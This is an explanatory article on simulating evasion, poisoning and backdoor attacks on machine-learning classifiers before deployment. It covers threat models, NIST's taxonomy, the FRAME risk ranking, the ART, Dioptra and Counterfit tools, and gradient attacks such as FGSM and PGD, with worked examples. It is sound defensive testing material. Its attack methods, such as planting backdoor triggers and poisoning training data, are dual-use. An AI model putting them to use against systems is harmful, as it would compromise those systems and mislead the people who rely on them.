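# Simulating evasion and poisoning attacks on AI systems before deployment

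## What attack simulators do, and how evasion differs from poisoning

An attack simulator is software that attacks a machine-learning model, or the process that trains it, under stated assumptions to measure the effect. Developers and security teams run it before a system goes into use. Most of the attacks they simulate are evasion or poisoning attacks. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input to a trained model so that the model gets it wrong. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes or adds training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Both exist for large language models too, but they are easiest to see in a classifier.

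A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as sorting emails into spam and legitimate mail. Developers train it on past examples, called training data, each labeled with the correct class and described by a list of numbers called features. One feature might record whether the word "invoice" occurs in an email. A training algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the labels. The trained classifier divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each class, and the border between the regions is called the decision boundary. An evasion attack changes an input so that it crosses this boundary, while a poisoning attack tampers with the training data so that the boundary itself moves.

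### Why accuracy on test data says little about an attacker

Developers normally hold back some labelled examples, the test data, and measure the share that the trained model gets right. When the inputs are unaltered, this share is the model's clean accuracy. It predicts later performance only if later inputs resemble the collected ones. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017) calls this the stationarity assumption. An adversary breaks it on purpose, as when a spammer rewrites a message because the filter caught the earlier version.

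Their spam experiment shows how much a test on unaltered data can miss. They took 20,000 emails from a public collection in order of date, trained on the first 10,000 and tested on the rest. They built eight candidate filters by combining two kinds of classifier, both of which give each word a weight and add up the weights, with four vocabulary sizes from 1,000 to 20,000 words. The eight performed about equally well on unaltered mail, so a designer would have had no reason to prefer one. They then simulated a spammer who knew every weight. For each spam email, the program went through the words from the heaviest weight to the lightest, inserted those that counted towards "legitimate", disguised those that counted towards "spam", and stopped after a fixed number of changes. All the spam got through after somewhere between 30 and 50 changes per email, depending on the filter. As the number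 of changes rose, the filters got worse at very different speeds, and logistic regression with 20,000 words clearly held up best. The program edited lists of features and not actual emails, so the experiment doesn't show whether a message with 40 altered words would still work as an advertisement.

The same paper reports a starker result for a security system that checks both a face and a fingerprint. At a setting where the ordinary test gave an impostor a 0.1% chance of acceptance, a perfect copy of the genuine user's face raised that chance to 10%, and a perfect copy of the fingerprint raised it to about 70%. Biggio and colleagues simulated these forgeries by replacing the impostor's matching score with the genuine user's score. This assumes a flawless forgery, which they concede may be too pessimistic. Even so, the results contradict the common belief that an impostor must forge both traits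 to get in.

Without simulation, designers learn about such weaknesses from attackers. *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field (Biggio and Roli, 2017), recounts the history of image spam. In 2005, spammers began putting their text inside attached pictures, where text filters could not read it. Defenders responded with lists of known spam images and software that extracts text from pictures, and spammers then added random noise to the pictures. Designers use simulation to try to work through some of these attacks and responses in advance, while they can still change the design, but it covers only the attacks that someone thought to simulate.

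### Evasion and three kinds of poisoning

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's reference vocabulary, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025; NIST AI 100-2 E2025), sorts attacks first by the stage at which they happen. Evasion happens at deployment, after training is over. The attacker modifies an input to produce an adversarial example, which stays close to the original by some measure of distance but gets a different answer from the model. The change to an image can be so small that a person can't see it.

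Poisoning belongs to the training stage, and its kinds differ in how much of the model's behaviour the attacker wants to spoil. (The NIST document also has a category for attackers who alter the model's parameters directly.)

Availability poisoning degrades a model's overall performance until the model is useless. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a popular open-source filter, with emails that each contained an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. The emails were spam, so the victim's system trained on them as spam and became a little more likely to treat any message containing those words as spam. With 101 such emails in a training set of 10,000, the filter marked so much legitimate mail as spam or doubtful that most users would have had no reason to keep it on. The 1% figure somewhat understates the size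 of the attack, because the emails were so long. At 2% of the messages, they held about seven times as many words as the whole original set of emails.

Targeted poisoning changes the model's answer on a few chosen inputs and leaves its other answers unchanged. Nelson and colleagues also tested a version of this, in which a contractor wants a rival's bid to go to the spam folder. The attacker guesses words that the bid will contain and sends spam full of them. When the simulated attacker guessed 30% of the words correctly and sent 300 emails to an inbox of 5,000, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the target messages, though there were only 20 targets. Nelson and colleagues classified this as an availability attack because it blocks legitimate mail. It fits better under targeted poisoning in NIST's terms because it affects only a small number of inputs.

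Backdoor poisoning plants a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. For example, an attacker might add a small patch to some of the training images and change their labels to a class of his choice. The model learns to associate the patch with that class. It then assigns the class to any image with the patch and classifies other images normally.

Vassilev and colleagues point out that availability poisoning does so much damage that it usually shows up in the standard performance figures. A good backdoor may not show up there at all. They also note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. The attacker must put a trigger into the training examples, then later put the same trigger on the input the model is meant to get wrong. So backdoors count as poisoning, but their last step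 happens when the model is in use, as in evasion.

Evasion and poisoning have separate histories. Researchers tricked spam filters by adding words to emails as early as 2004, and Biggio and Roli complain that many later papers date the whole field from the work on deep networks ten years afterwards. According to NIST, the first known poisoning attack came in 2006, when *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, by Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues, described an attack on Polygraph. This system finds byte patterns common to suspicious network traffic and uses them to recognise computer worms. Polygraph's designers had reported that it could cope with 80% irrelevant traffic, but a worm could stop it from reliably producing useful patterns by sending a tailored decoy with each copy of itself, which made only 50% of the traffic irrelevant. The SpamBayes poisoning attacks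 followed in 2008. In 2013 two groups, one around Christian Szegedy and one around Battista Biggio, independently found an efficient general method of evasion. They computed the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input moves the model's score fastest, and changed the input in that direction. In 2017 *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, introduced the backdoor, first in a classifier of handwritten digits.

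### A worked example

Suppose a filter gives each item a single score and is trained on six items. The benign ones score 1, 2 and 3, and the malicious ones score 7, 8 and 9. Training sets the threshold halfway between the average scores of the two classes. The averages are 2 and 8, so the threshold is 5. The filter blocks anything that scores above 5, and it classifies all six items correctly.

An attacker has a malicious item that scores 6. He evades the filter by altering the item until it scores 4.9 and passes. The filter is unchanged, but the alteration may have made the item less effective.

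To poison the filter, the attacker leaves the item alone and gets three items into the training data, each with a score of 8 and the label "benign". The benign average is now (1 + 2 + 3 + 8 + 8 + 8) / 6 = 5, the malicious average is still 8, and the threshold rises to 6.5. The item at 6 now passes. All six original items are still on the correct side of the threshold, so a test on them still shows a clean accuracy of 100%.

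The number of poisoned items matters, and in a case this small the whole range is easy to compute.

| Poisoned items at 8 | Benign average | Threshold | Item at 6 | Original six classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.00 | blocked | 6 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 5.75 | blocked | 6 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 6.20 | passes | 6 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 6.50 | passes | 6 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 7.00 | passes | 5 |

One poisoned item is too few for the attack to work, and two are enough. Six are too many, because the threshold then rises to 7. The filter blocks only scores above the threshold, so the original malicious item at 7 gets through and reveals the attack. With fewer than six, the filter still blocks all the original malicious items. With three, the threshold is 6.5, so the filter also blocks the poisoned items, which score 8 but are labelled "benign". An owner who measured accuracy on the polluted data would therefore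 find three errors in nine items. The same attack does not show up on trusted test data, where one would most expect to catch it.

Availability poisoning affects the same filter differently. Six extra items at 1, labeled "malicious", pull the malicious average down to about 3.3 and the threshold down to about 2.7. The filter then blocks the benign item at 3, and ordinary testing reveals the error.

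### What the attacker knows

In the example, the attacker knew that the threshold was 5. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three levels of such knowledge and treat what the attacker can change separately.

A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the training data, the model's architecture and its settings. Few real attackers know this much, but testers assume it to test against the worst case. Against the toy filter, a white-box attacker can choose 4.9 on the first try, or work out in advance that two poisoned items are enough.

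A gray-box attacker knows part of the system. He might know the architecture but not the parameters, or have data similar to the training data. Suppose he knows that the threshold lies halfway between the averages but has never seen the six training items. He collects his own examples, with benign scores of 1, 2 and 4 and malicious scores of 7, 8 and 9, and uses them to build a stand-in filter, known as a surrogate model. Its threshold is about 5.17. An item altered to score 5.1 gets past the surrogate but not the real filter, so he should aim for a score some margin below the surrogate's threshold.

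A black-box attacker can observe only what the system returns to queries. He submits variants at 5.5, 5.2 and 4.9 and sees which one passes. This takes repeated attempts, which somebody may notice. Biggio and Roli add that even this attacker knows what the system is for and needs some idea of which modifications could change its decision. For example, inserting code that never runs will have no effect on a malware detector that judges programs by what they do when they run.

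### Attacking a model and attacking a training process

An evasion simulator needs a finished model. It alters inputs and records the model's answers without changing the model. A poisoning simulator needs the training process, because the model it tests doesn't exist until it has been trained on the altered data. Biggio and colleagues simulate evasion by altering only the test set, and poisoning by altering only the training set.

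Testing a poisoning attack at several strengths requires training the model again at each one. In their dictionary attack experiments, Nelson and colleagues tried six shares of attack emails, from 0.1% to 10%, and repeated each over ten divisions of the data. They therefore had to train sixty filters to test one version of the attack at one training set size. That much training was practical for a spam filter in 2008 but would be infeasible for a large neural network.

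An evasion result also applies to one set of trained parameters, whereas a poisoning result applies to a training recipe and can help to choose between recipes. Biggio and colleagues made such a comparison with a detector that learns what normal web traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. They started from 20,000 normal packets and added growing numbers of fake ones that had the same mix of bytes as real intrusions. One training setting controls how closely the model fits each training example. The tight setting did slightly better on clean data, but with about 1% of poison in the training set it already did worse than the loose one, whose performance barely changed until the poison passed 30%. The tight model had learned to treat a small region around every fake packet as normal, and the later intrusions fell inside those regions. The simulation favored the attacker, since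 it copied the fake packets' features from the same intrusions used in the test. A real attacker would have to plan the intrusion before poisoning the data and then stick to the plan.

A backdoor simulator needs access to both the training data and the trained model. It has to plant a trigger in the data, train the model, and then compare the model's answers to the same inputs with and without the trigger.

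A firm that buys a finished model can run evasion tests on it, through queries alone if necessary. It cannot rerun the supplier's training with poisoned data added, so it can simulate poisoning only with the supplier's help or in further training it does itself. Gu and colleagues considered a customer who outsources training and then checks the model on their own samples. The backdoored networks they trained achieved state-of-the-art performance on the customer's samples.

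## Specifying the attacker and choosing the software

Nelson and colleagues made a spam filter unusable with 101 emails full of dictionary words in a training set of 10,000. The risk to another filter depends on how many emails an attacker could get into its training data and who would label them. A threat model records such details under the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and budget, and most of its entries later become settings in the attack software.

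### A threat model that a test can check

The requirement that "the detector should withstand manipulated files" is untestable because it doesn't specify how much manipulation the attacker may use or how many failures are acceptable.

Specifying an attacker starts with the goal. Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals into availability (making the system useless to others), integrity (making the system give the wrong answers the attacker wants) and privacy (extracting information about the training data or the model). These categories are too broad for a test. Availability covers both the dictionary emails and energy-latency attacks, in which an attacker sends a trained model inputs that take unusually long to process. A usable goal specifies the inputs and the wrong answer, such as "a program that steals passwords is classified as 'harmless'".

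Access covers what the attacker can change and what he can see. An attacker who cannot alter the training data or the source code may still be able to read them, and Vassilev and colleagues note that this access may be crucial for the stronger white-box attacks. The entry on knowledge should also cover the defences. If the detector cuts unused bytes off every file before classifying it, for example, the threat model has to state whether the attacker knows this. If he does, he can mount an adaptive attack, which is designed with the defence in mind.

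The budget limits how much the attacker can change, query or submit. The tester should then fix a success criterion before the run, because otherwise the system's owner can pick the most flattering figure afterwards. Suppose a detector blocks 480 of 500 malicious programs, and an evasion simulator with 1,000 queries per program gets 24 of the 480 through. The attack success rate is 5% per blocked program, but about 0.005% per query. Counting the 20 programs that passed without any alteration, 8.8% of all the malicious programs now pass.

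The test also needs enough attempts to detect a low success rate. If the simulator gets none of 300 programs through, the true success rate could still be around 1%, since an attack that works on 1% of programs would fail on all 300 about one time in twenty. To rule out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence, the tester needs about 3,000 programs.

### The six capabilities

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities that attackers of classifiers and similar models may have:

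- Training data control: the attacker can insert or modify some of the training examples.
- Testing data control: he can alter the inputs that the finished model receives.
- Query access: he can submit inputs and receive predictions, either as labels or as confidence scores.
- Model control: he can change the parameters, for example by sending bad updates in federated learning, where many devices train one model together.
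- Source code control: he can change the training program or a library it uses, such as its random number generator.
- Label limit: he cannot choose the labels of the examples he poisons. This is a restriction more than a capability.

Each simulation takes some of these for granted.

| Simulated attack | What the attacker must have |
|---|---|
| White-box evasion | Testing data control, full knowledge of the system |
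| Black-box evasion by repeated queries | Testing data control, query access |
| Availability or targeted poisoning | Training data control, usually with a choice of labels |
| Clean-label poisoning | Training data control under a label limit |
| Backdoor poisoning | Training data control and testing data control |
| Tampering with parameters | Model control |

An owner can use the table to rule out tests. If only the firm's own staff can add to the training data, an outsider cannot carry out the poisoning attacks in the middle rows, and the owner can move those tests to a separate threat model for insiders or suppliers. The table also shows a gap in what poisoning simulators cover. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker who controls the source code can also plant a backdoor, particularly when the owner outsources training. This attacker does not need to change the training records,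 so a test that only adds poisoned records cannot show how well the system would withstand the attack.

### Turning access into settings

For evasion, the main setting is the perturbation budget, ε, which is the maximum distance allowed between the original input x and the altered input x′. A value of ε is meaningful only with a specified distance measure. If distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, an ε of 8 on an image with values from 0 to 255 lets the simulator change every pixel by up to 8. This measure is poorly suited to program files, because changing one byte by 1 can stop the program from running. For these files, the tester might measure distance by the number of bytes added and leave the existing bytes unchanged.

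A black-box test must also specify how many queries the attacker can make and what each reply contains. The toy filter from the previous section blocks scores above 5. An attacker who sees only "blocked" or "passed", and knows that the threshold lies between 4 and 6, can halve the remaining range with each query and locate the threshold to within 0.002 in ten queries. Real inputs have thousands of features, so the search takes far more queries, and an attacker limited to 100 can be much weaker than one limited to 100,000.

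For poisoning, the main setting is the number of records the attacker can add. If he adds k records to n clean ones, his share is k/(n + k). The tester should report both the number and the share, because the attacker has to produce all k records whatever share they make up. The tester should also specify when the attacker can add records, since they can accumulate. If the owner retrains every month and keeps old data, an attacker who can submit 100 records a month may have 1,200 in the training set after a year.

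Whether an attack works can depend on who controls the labels. In the toy example, the attacker raised the threshold from 5 to 6.5 with three items that scored 8 and carried the label "benign". If the owner's analysts instead label every submission and correctly call the three items malicious, the malicious average stays at 8, the threshold stays at 5, and the attack has no effect. The attacker would then need items that score 8 and really are benign.

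### Deciding which attacks to simulate first

A complete threat model may still allow dozens of attacks. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) ranks them for owners who know their system but have no training in attacks on machine learning. The owner picks one threat actor, such as a customer or an employee, and answers a questionnaire about how easy various steps would be for that actor and how much harm each kind of attack would do. FRAME turns the answers into numbers between 0 and 1, then computes a risk score out of 10 for each attack by multiplying its feasibility, its success rate in published research and its impact.

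One of Shapira and colleagues' six test systems looks for malware and phishing in email. The chosen attacker is an outsider who can send emails and see whether they arrive. FRAME's top-ranked attack, with a score of 7.48, was evasion by trial and error, in which the attacker keeps altering an email until the filter delivers it. The researchers kept the system owners' answers confidential, so the factor values given here are based on invented answers. The attack depends on four factors: how much the owner designs features by hand (0.8 in the attacker's favour), how strictly the system checks incoming data (0.6), how much feedback it gives (0.5) and how easily the attacker can submit inputs (1.0).

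| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 1.0 | 0.24 |
| Rescaled feasibility | position between the least and most feasible attacks, on a logarithmic scale | 0.92 |
| Success rate in published research | (2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6) / 3 | 0.73 |
| Likelihood | 0.92 × 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Impact | one kind of harm, with severity 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Risk score | 0.67 × 0.9 × 10 | 6.0 |

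The rescaling formula is (log(F + c) − min) / (max − min), where F is the feasibility, c is a small constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero, and min and max are the lowest and highest values of log(F + c) among all attacks on the system. The row assumes that c is 0.001 and that feasibility ranges from 0 to 0.4 across the attacks. Rescaling greatly shrinks differences in feasibility. An attack with a tenth of the row's feasibility, 0.024, would still get 0.54. The most feasible attack gets 1 on any system, however well protected, so a score of 6 need not mean the same risk on two different systems.

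For the success rate, FRAME looks up published attacks under matching conditions. If there is no exact match, it averages over looser matches, giving more weight to the closer ones. In the row, the closer group succeeded 80% of the time and has a weight of 2, while the looser group succeeded 60% of the time and has a weight of 1. FRAME also calculates a separate likelihood for attacks on physical objects, such as a sticker on a road sign, and combines the two. For email, the physical likelihood is zero, so it doesn't affect the result.

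The impact formula printed in the paper appears to contain a mistake. It multiplies the values of (1 − severity), so a more harmful attack gets a lower risk score, which is the opposite of what the accompanying text describes. Here the formula gives an impact of 0.1 and a risk score of 0.7. The row above instead uses one minus that product, which matches the text.

After the calculation, FRAME sets some attacks' scores to zero. Attacks that need confidence scores score zero if the system gives the attacker only decisions. White-box attacks score zero unless the attacker has complete knowledge of the model or full access to its workings. An owner can apply these two rules by hand without doing the calculation.

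Multiplying the factors tends to rank poisoning attacks lower, because they usually depend on more factors. FRAME's mapping links one black-box form of availability poisoning to nine factors. If every factor scored 0.7, the product would be 0.24 for four factors and 0.04 for nine. No poisoning attack reached the top five for the email system. But a clean-label backdoor ranked first, with a score of 7.0, for a system that steers mobile network traffic, where the attacker's own devices supply data for retraining.

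The reliability of such a ranking depends on its inputs. Shapira and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o to extract the success rates from academic papers. When they checked 50 randomly chosen records by hand, they rated the accuracy at 0.8 on average. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the publications and cybersecurity for 21%, so there is less evidence for malware detectors than for image classifiers. Researchers also tend to publish attacks that work, which probably inflates the success rates.

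The validation is weaker than it appears from the numbers. Three experts rated the rankings 9 out of 10 on average, but they were judging rankings they had been shown, and the system owners likewise only agreed or disagreed with FRAME's list. The evaluation didn't include attacks on the six systems. The experts also noticed that the questionnaire has no question about the number of queries, although monitoring could catch an attack that needs many. FRAME seems useful for deciding what to simulate first, but its scores shouldn't replace the simulation.

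### What the software does

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, or ART, is a Python library that covers evasion and poisoning, along with attacks that copy a model or extract information about its training data. IBM started it and later donated it to the Linux Foundation, according to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*. A tester first wraps the model in an ART object, so the same commands work on models from different machine-learning frameworks. ART includes a wrapper for black-box models. The tester then chooses an attack, sets its budget, generates altered inputs and compares the model's answers to the original and altered inputs. The documentation lists more than fifty evasion attacks, though some are versions of the same attack for different frameworks.

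For poisoning, ART generates the poisoned data and the tester's own script retrains the model. In a small example on nbviewer, a site that displays programming notebooks, the script trains a classifier on two measurements of iris flowers and uses ART to compute a single poisoned point. It then retrains the classifier with that point included, which visibly moves the decision boundary.

The default settings in such software do not replace a threat model. For example, one backdoor attack in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox poisons 5% of the data unless the tester changes the setting. In a training set of 200,000 files, that would be 10,000 files, far more than many attackers could submit.

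NIST built Dioptra for a different job, organising many experiments. The project's introduction, NIST's *Motivation*, explains that the possible combinations of attacks, defences, models and datasets multiply quickly. Ten attacks, five defences, four models and three datasets make 600 experiments. Dioptra lets a tester swap one of these parts and leave the others alone. According to NIST's *Dioptra*, the software also takes snapshots of everything an experiment used and keeps the full history, so that somebody else can repeat the run. This matters to buyers and auditors, whom NIST names among the intended users. Dioptra can import existing Python packages as plugins, so a team can use it with an attack library.

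Microsoft wrote Counterfit for security staff who have little experience of machine learning. Microsoft had surveyed 28 organisations, and 25 said they lacked the right tools for securing their AI systems. Counterfit is a command-line program that runs attacks from ART and from TextAttack, a library of attacks on text models. It can target systems in the cloud or on a company's own machines. It logs each attack and can scan many models at regular intervals. Microsoft describes it as a tool for evading and stealing models and doesn't mention poisoning.

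| | ART | Dioptra | Counterfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Evasion, poisoning, model copying, privacy | Evasion, poisoning and privacy, depending on the plugins | Evasion, model copying |
| Access needed | From full access down to queries alone, depending on the attack | Depends on the attack | Queries to the target |
| Retraining | The tester's script does it | Possible as a step in an experiment | No |
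| Data types | Images, tables, audio, video and others | Depends on the plugins; NIST's own example uses images | Text, images, generic input |
| State of maintenance | Newest version in June 2026 was 1.20.1 | Version 1.1.0, under active development in May 2026 | Last code change in October 2023, as of March 2025 |

ART's documentation still lists MXNet and the first version of TensorFlow, but the project has since dropped both, as the release notes in NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* show. That release also removed attacks that existed only for those frameworks, so a tester should check that the installed version includes an attack before writing it into a plan. A more serious problem is a critical vulnerability in ART up to and including version 1.20.1, listed in releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. One component loads model files unsafely, so a malicious file could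 run code on the tester's machine. Anyone who uses ART to examine models from outside sources should do so on an isolated computer.

Dioptra is the younger project. It was in a preliminary state until 26 July 2024, according to a NIST spokesperson in SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*. Counterfit appears dormant, based on data from the software index Ecosyste.ms. A team that adopts it now may need older versions of the libraries it depends on.

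Several other tools have narrower purposes. Foolbox is another library of evasion attacks, and Shapira and colleagues group it with ART as a way to measure how well a model withstands them. AutoAttack, which is also included in ART, is a fixed sequence of four evasion attacks that needs no tuning for each model. RobustBench uses it to compare published image classifiers in a public ranking. BackdoorBench collects backdoor attacks and defences, which it trains and compares under common settings. TrojAI, a US government research programme, tests methods of detecting backdoors. In its test rounds, NIST supplies trained models, some of which contain backdoors, and other teams submit programs that try to identify those models. An owner who wants to know whether a purchased model contains a backdoor faces much the same task.

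### A specification for a malware detector

Suppose a company runs a detector that labels program files "harmless" or "malicious" and shows customers only the label. Once a month the company retrains it from scratch on the latest 200,000 files customers submitted, 20,000 of them new. A panel of analysts labels the files. The attacker is an outsider with ten customer accounts, each of which can submit 100 files a month. He knows the file format and the general type of model, and he has collected similar files of his own, but he has not seen the training data or the model's parameters.

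| | Evasion test | Poisoning test |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A malicious program gets the label "harmless" | After retraining, malicious programs with a chosen 64-byte sequence at the end get the label "harmless" |
| What he can change | Bytes that the program never executes | The files he submits, and later the malicious programs |
| What he can see | The label of each submission | The label of each submission |
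| Control of training labels | None needed | None; the analysts decide |
| Budget | 10% added to the file size; 1,000 queries per program | 0, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 of the 200,000 training files |
| One attempt | One program that the detector blocks in its original form, with all its queries | One such program with the sequence added, submitted once |
| Number of attempts | 300 | The same 300 for each trained model |
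| The detector fails if | More than 15 programs get through and still work | With 1,000 poisoned files, at least 15 more programs get through than with none, and clean accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point |

The poison budgets depend on how many files the attacker can submit through its accounts. With ten accounts, it can submit 1,000 files in a month, or 0.5% of the training set. Each file stays in the set for ten months, so an attacker who used every account for that long could reach 10,000 files, or 5%, which happens to be the default in the ART attack mentioned above. The company uses the one-month budget to decide whether the detector passes and reports the results for the larger budget separately.

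The budget of zero is a control. The 64-byte sequence alone may get some programs past a detector trained without poisoned data, and the company shouldn't attribute those evasions to the backdoor. The condition on clean accuracy is there because the company's ordinary checks would stop the release of a visibly worse model, and the attacker would gain nothing. The company trains five models at each of the four budgets, twenty in all, to see how much the results vary by chance, and averages the results for each budget. The company could use Dioptra to keep the records.

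ART's black-box wrapper can connect the detector to the evasion attacks, but the company has to write its own code to check that each altered program still runs and does its damage on an isolated machine. Attempts that fail this check don't count. The company may also want to run Malware Gradient Descent, a white-box attack on malware detectors that ART lists. FRAME would score that attack zero because this attacker doesn't know the model. The company could still run it as a worst-case check and report the result beside the others, without using it to decide whether the detector passes.

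The two tests also share the same 1,000 submissions a month, so an attacker who uses them all to probe the detector has none left for poisoning. The analysts correctly label his probes as malicious, and next month's detector trains on them, so an altered program that gets through in March may fail in April. The company should therefore repeat the successful evasions against the retrained model before it reports how long they keep working.

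## Running an evasion simulation

A threat model specifies which inputs an evasion attacker can change and by how much. The simulator then searches within those limits for the change that does the most damage. The search method depends on whether the simulator has access to the model's parameters or only to its outputs. Researchers developed most of these methods on image classifiers, where every pixel value can change slightly and the result is still an image. Program files and text allow fewer changes, so testers have to adapt the methods to them.

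### The attack as an optimisation problem

The loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from the correct answer. For a classifier, it is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Training adjusts the parameters to make the loss small. An evasion attack leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to make the loss large:

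maximise L(x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, y is its correct label, δ is the change to the input, ‖δ‖ is the size of that change and L is the loss. *Evasion Attacks* (Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer, 2026) shows a handwritten 7 that a classifier recognised with a probability of 0.9986, a loss of about 0.001. After the attack, the classifier gave the digit 1 a probability of 0.7069. That left at most 0.2931 for the 7, so the loss was at least 1.2.

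This version of the attack is untargeted, because any wrong answer will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, so the simulator instead minimises the loss computed as if that answer were correct. *Testing the limits* (Zarras et al., 2025) measures untargeted attacks by the accuracy that remains and targeted attacks by the share of inputs that end up in the chosen class. The paper also points out that the simulator must reproduce any processing that happens before the input reaches the model, such as resizing an image. Otherwise, the simulator computes the gradient for a slightly different system.

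### Measuring the size of a change

Most tests measure ε with one of two distances. The L∞ distance, which the previous section used for pixels, is the largest change to any single feature. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing two features by −0.3 and +0.3 gives an L∞ distance of 0.3 and an L2 distance of about 0.42.

The two measures allow quite different attacks. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so an image is 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. The usual budgets for it are 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2. An attacker who changes every number by 8/255 produces an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. An attacker who spreads the L2 budget evenly can change each number by only about 0.009, but one who uses it all on a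 single number can move that number by half its full range, far more than the L∞ budget allows. A score under one measure therefore can't replace a score under the other.

### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest white-box attack. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once, then moves every feature by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

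x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient)

The sign function keeps the direction for each feature and discards the size. This suits the L∞ budget, under which each feature can move by ε independently of the others.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step leaves the allowed region, PGD moves the input back to the nearest point inside it, which is the "projection" in the name. For L∞, it cuts any feature's total change that exceeds ε back to ε. For L2, it shrinks the whole change until its length is ε.

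Suppose a classifier computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and labels an item malicious when the score is above zero. A malicious item has x = (0.6, 0.4), so its score is 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8 and the classifier labels it correctly. The attacker has an L∞ budget of 0.3 and takes steps of 0.1. Lowering x₁ or raising x₂ lowers the score, so each step subtracts 0.1 from x₁ and adds 0.1 to x₂.

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | Score | Largest change so far |
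|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 4, before projection | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4, after projection | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.3 |

The third step gets the item past the classifier. The fourth would lower the score further, but it exceeds the budget, so the projection returns the item to its position after the third step.

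With a budget of ε, the attacker can lower this score by 2ε through x₁ and by ε through x₂, or 3ε in total. The item reaches the boundary when 3ε = 0.8, so the critical ε, above which the attack succeeds, is 0.8/3, or about 0.267. For any linear score, the largest possible drop is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. This helps explain why changes too small to see can fool an image classifier. If a score had 3,072 weights of size 0.01, changing every input by 8/255 could shift it by 0.96.

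FGSM would have reached (0.3, 0.7) in a single step, because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere. Neural networks are not linear, and one long step can overshoot. Take a classifier with a single feature and the score 20(x − 0.45)² − 0.1, where a positive score is again correct. An input at 0.6 scores 0.35. FGSM with ε = 0.3 moves it to 0.3, on the far side of the dip, where the score is still 0.35. PGD with steps of 0.1 moves it to 0.5 after one step, where the score is −0.05 and the input is misclassified.

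Hummel and colleagues measured the difference on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained a small network and attacked it on the test images with both methods, using 20 steps of size 0.01 for PGD. The distance measure was L∞, on pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Accuracy at ε = | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under FGSM | 98.63% | 97.67% | 95.03% | 84.62% | 60.20% | 27.89% | 1.72% |
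| Under PGD | 98.63% | 97.58% | 93.90% | 75.14% | 32.47% | 6.02% | 0.41% |

At ε = 0.15, a tester who ran only FGSM would have reported nearly twice the model's accuracy under PGD. The two attacks give nearly the same results at the smallest budgets, where neither lowers accuracy much.

PGD often begins at a random point inside the allowed region, and testers may run it from several such points and keep the best result. The starting point made little difference here, with accuracy staying between 32.36% and 32.54% over five random starts at ε = 0.15. The number and size of the steps need more care. Twenty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.2, so at ε = 0.30 many pixels could not reach the edge of the allowed region. The PGD accuracy of 0.41% in the last column may therefore be slightly too high, but the error is too small to matter much.

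Hummel and colleagues also tested a spam classifier for text messages. They applied a fixed series of edits to a few spam messages, such as replacing an "o" with a zero, adding spaces and appending "Thanks for your time." No message's classification changed from spam to legitimate. The procedure did not use the model to choose the edits, and they call it a robustness evaluation rather than an attack. The result shows only how the classifier handles those particular edits, and a search might have found more effective ones.

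### Finding the smallest change that works

FGSM and PGD fix ε and try to increase the model's loss as much as possible within that limit. Other attacks look for the smallest δ that changes the model's answer. Both approaches are old. NIST notes that Szegedy's group minimised the L2 norm of δ in its early work on neural networks, while Biggio's group looked for the inputs that a classifier would misclassify with the greatest confidence.

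DeepFool, an untargeted attack for L2 distances, treats the network as linear around the current input. It computes the shortest step to the decision boundary under that assumption, takes it, and repeats until the answer changes. The score in the hand example is linear, so one step is enough. The shortest L2 distance is the score divided by the length of the gradient, 0.8/√5, or about 0.358. The change is (−0.32, +0.16), which puts the item at (0.28, 0.56), exactly on the boundary. An L2 budget of 0.3 would be too small because it could lower the score only to about 0.13, although the same ε of 0.3 was enough under L∞.

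The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the change to the input plus a weighted penalty that stays positive until the model gives the wrong answer. If the weight is too small, the result is a tiny change that doesn't fool the model, and if it is too large, the attack succeeds with a bigger change than necessary. The attack therefore tries several weights. Different versions measure the change with L2, L∞ or L0, which is the number of features changed.

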